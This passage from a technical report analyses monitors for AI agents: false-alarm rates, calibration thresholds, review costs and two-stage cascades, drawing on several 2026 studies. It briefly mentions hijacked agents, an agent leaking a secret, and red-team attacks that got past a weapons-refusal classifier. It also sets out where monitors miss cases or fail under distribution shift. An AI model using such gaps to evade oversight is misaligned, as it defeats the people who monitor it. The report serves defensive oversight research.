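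On AgentDojo, adding activations to the text did not help. The monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 bad cases at the 5 percent setting. The contrast between these two results is slightly exaggerated, because Gao calculated the AUROC over single attempts, while each of the 38 cases groups up to ten attempts. The 38 cases also fell short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. The agents ran on a 7-billion-parameter model and faced one kind of attack, so the result does not show that activation monitors make poor alarms in general.

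### False alarms per task

An agent may give a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm during one task. If each chance has a false-alarm rate of p and the n chances are independent, the probability of no false alarm is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so

false-alarm rate per task = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.05 and ten chances, the rate per task is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 percent. Keeping it at 5 percent would require a rate of about 0.5 percent per chance. These calculations assume the chances are independent, which they rarely are in practice. At 5 percent per chance, the rate per task could be anywhere from 5 percent, if the ten alarms always went off together, to 50 percent, if no two ever did. Finding the actual rate therefore requires measuring it on whole tasks.

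Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, trained a probe on a model's activations to predict when an AI agent is about to reveal a secret that another agent keeps asking for. With a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of harmless model calls, the probe caught 82 percent of the calls that leaked the secret. But the test episodes had about 20 scored calls each, so if false alarms were independent, 64 percent of harmless episodes would have at least one. Raghav found that stopping the agent at any alarm would indeed halt most harmless episodes. The activations added little, since a word-count classifier trained on the same calls had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for the probe.

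The hit rate also depends on how many attempts at each case are counted. On AgentDojo, Gao counted a false alarm for a case if the monitor flagged any safe attempt at it, which suits a system that retries its tasks. The text-only monitor caught 2 of 38 bad cases when all ten attempts counted, compared with 5 of 14 when only the first attempt counted and the threshold was reset for the 5 percent limit.

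### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

To set a threshold, a developer scores harmless calibration cases and places the threshold at or near the highest score. With too few cases, the highest score may be low by chance, and the monitor will raise more false alarms than intended.

Let t be the score that exactly 5 percent of all harmless cases exceed. The strictest threshold the data can supply is the highest of the m calibration scores. It breaks the 5 percent limit only if all m scores fall below t, which happens with probability 0.95^m. To be 95 percent confident of keeping to the limit, the developer needs

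0.95^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4.

A 5 percent limit on the false alarm rate requires at least 59 independent harmless cases. A 10 percent limit requires 29, a 1 percent limit 299, and a 0.1 percent limit 2,995. Several attempts at the same task don't count as independent cases.

ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent harmless calibration cases, so Gao could not certify a threshold for either limit and set none. Reporting zero false alarms there would have been misleading, because a monitor without a threshold never raises an alarm. The high-stakes setting had 69 such cases, just enough to use the highest score as the threshold for the 5 percent limit. This cautious threshold helps explain why the actual false-alarm rates were 1 percent or less.

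Coarse scores cause a similar problem. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports that with a 10 percent limit, 25 of 48 runs never raised an alert. The monitors sorted cases into so few risk levels that even the highest contained too many harmless cases.

The calculation also assumes that the calibration cases resemble the cases the monitor will be used on. AgentDojo had plenty of harmless calibration cases (100), but the main monitors' thresholds for a 10 percent limit produced false alarms on 14 or 15 of the 75 harmless test cases, or 19 to 20 percent. If the two sets had been alike, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2 percent, so the cause was almost certainly distribution shift.

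An alarm threshold can fail on a new kind of work even when the detector still ranks cases well. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained detectors on four kinds of work, such as email and coding, and tested them on a fifth. One detector kept an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96 on every new kind of work. At an unchanged threshold, however, its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1 percent on familiar work to between 5 and 11 percent on three of the new kinds. On the other two, its hit rate fell from 80 percent to 62 and 35 percent. For another detector, resetting the threshold with 200 unlabelled cases from the new kind of work lowered the false-alarm rate from between 50 and 72 percent to between 22 and 31 percent, still far too high for most uses.

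### The price of an extra catch

To estimate the workload from Gao's figures for the high-stakes texts, suppose a company receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them high-stakes, and a person reviews every alarm.

| Monitor and limit | High-stakes requests caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, 5% | 38 | about 330 | 10% |
| Combined, 5% | 64 | about 660 | 9% |
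| Text only, 10% | 67 | about 4,970 | 1.3% |
| Combined, 10% | 74 | about 2,320 | 3.1% |

At the stricter setting, the combined monitor catches 26 more high-stakes requests than the text-only monitor and raises about 330 more false alarms, which means about 12 extra reviews for each extra catch. With a lower threshold, the text-only monitor catches about as many requests as the combined monitor does at the stricter setting, but raises more than seven times as many false alarms. Lowering the combined monitor's threshold as well would add ten catches, with about 167 extra reviews for each.

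Whether 12 reviews are a good price depends on what a miss costs. Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, gives the general rule. Let π be the share of bad cases, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The expected cost of errors per case is

π(1 − H) × cost of a miss + (1 − π)F × cost of a false alarm.

If a new monitor raises the hit rate by ΔH and the false-alarm rate by ΔF, it lowers this total when

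cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > (ΔF/ΔH) × (1 − π)/π.

For the two monitors at the stricter setting, ΔF/ΔH is about 0.0125. In the table, each monitor's hit and false-alarm rates are assumed to stay constant as the share of high-stakes requests changes.

| High-stakes requests | Extra false alarms per extra catch | Miss cost at which the combined monitor pays, at $2 a review | The same, at $20 a review |
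|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.2 | $2.50 | $25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12.5 | $25 | $250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 125 | $250 | $2,500 |

Having no monitor is also a baseline. If 1 request in 1,000 is high-stakes, the text-only monitor raises almost nine false alarms for each high-stakes request it catches. At $20 a review, neither monitor is worth using if missing a high-stakes request costs less than about $175. The text-only monitor is the better choice between $175 and $250, and the combined monitor is better above $250.

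The example shows how to do the calculation, but its figures are too uncertain for a real budget. The two false-alarm rates correspond to one and two false alarms among the 302 harmless texts in McKenzie and colleagues' medical test set. The 95 percent interval for one in 302 runs from about 0.01 to 1.8 percent, so the text-only monitor's 330 false alarms could be anywhere from about 10 to 1,800. Gao did not measure what reviews cost or how much harm an alarm prevents.

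Developers who choose a threshold by weighting errors are also deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed attack, even if they don't state the number. Kramár and colleagues give the false alarm rate ten times the weight of the miss rate. If 1 request in 1,000 is an attack, there are 999 harmless requests for every attack, so this weighting treats one miss as being as bad as about 100 false alarms, even though the larger weight is on false alarms.

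Liu used the rule to test whether a team of AI agents catches enough extra defects to justify its extra false alarms. Either one agent checked synthetic credit memos against all six requirements, or three agents checked two requirements each. With Claude Haiku 5.5, using the team instead of one agent raised the hit rate from 82.5 to 87.7 percent and the false-alarm rate from 1.3 to 2.5 percent. If 1 percent of the checks involved a defect, a miss would have to cost at least 22 times as much as a false alarm for the team to be worthwhile.

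Running the single agent three times and flagging anything it flagged at least once, a simpler baseline, worked better than the team. It caught 92.9 percent of defects with 2.9 percent false alarms, although it used more computation. Liu compared five arrangements at a defect share of 2 percent, weighting a miss 1 to 200 times as heavily as a false alarm. The team never had the lowest weighted error on any of the four models.

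Reviews may become less reliable as alarms increase, because tired reviewers make mistakes. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 actions perfectly and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further action, down to 20 percent. The reviewer missed 57 percent of the dangerous actions when shown every action, but 42 percent of them got through when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64 percent of actions. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, which nobody has measured for this kind of work. In the costed example, if reviewers recognise 95 percent of the real cases among the text-only monitor's alarms, of which there are about 370, the combined monitor loses its advantage when they recognise fewer than 56 percent of the real cases among its 720 alarms.

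### Cheap screening and costly checking

A cascade reduces the number of reviews by using two monitors in turn. A cheap one screens everything, and a more expensive one checks the cases the first flags as suspicious or uncertain. In the costed example, the text-only monitor could screen at its looser threshold and pass on 67 high-stakes requests and about 4,970 harmless ones. Suppose a language model then flags 90 percent of the high-stakes requests and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Reviewers would receive 60 high-stakes requests and about 250 false alarms.

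That is better on both counts than the text-only monitor at its stricter setting. If the language model alone read all the traffic with the same error rates, it would catch 90 high-stakes requests, but it would raise about 5,000 false alarms and read 20 times as many requests. So the first-stage monitor can be useful in the cascade even though it would be a poor alarm by itself.

The invented error rates are probably optimistic, because the harmless cases that the first monitor wrongly flags tend to be harder to classify. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged 12 percent of ordinary harmless sessions and 39 percent of harmless sessions designed to look suspicious. A cascade like this can't catch anything the first monitor misses, so the first monitor needs a high hit rate more than a low false-alarm rate. McKenzie and colleagues' probes suit that role, since they caught far more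 high-stakes conversations at false-alarm rates of 20 to 40 percent than at 1 percent.

Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds instead of one. Their probe clears requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one and sends the rest to a Gemini model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, this cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything, with no apparent loss of accuracy. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, a cascade matched a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters while using that model on only 40 percent of conversations. But no cascade was more accurate than their best monitor, a prompted model with 70 billion parameters.

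*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic tested on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a fine-tuned language model. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score and the model's. The system would have refused 0.05 percent of queries, so its false-alarm rate is at most about 0.05 percent.

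The saving follows from a simple sum. If the first stage costs a fraction c of what the second costs per exchange, and a share s of exchanges goes on to the second stage, then

cost of the cascade = c + s,

where 1 is the cost of running the second stage on everything. In Anthropic's earlier cascade, the first stage was a language model about a third as expensive as the second, and about 10 percent of traffic went on, for a total of 0.43. A probe costs almost nothing, so the new total is about 0.055, roughly eight times lower. The paper also reports a 40-fold saving over a single large classifier, but part of that came from a newer, more efficient classifier that would have saved money without a cascade.

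The probe also improved accuracy. On recorded attacks, it did slightly worse than the fine-tuned language model, but averaging their scores stopped more attacks than either did alone. Averaging the scores of two language models helped much less, because their errors were more alike. In live attacks, testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts against the cascade and two in 226,000 against the single classifier, too few to tell which is safer.

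Adding a second stage does not always fix a poor alarm. Raghav added a text check after the probe, but stopping the agent at any remaining alarm would still have halted most harmless episodes. The probe mainly detected that the agent was about to disclose something, so it also flagged disclosures the rules allowed.
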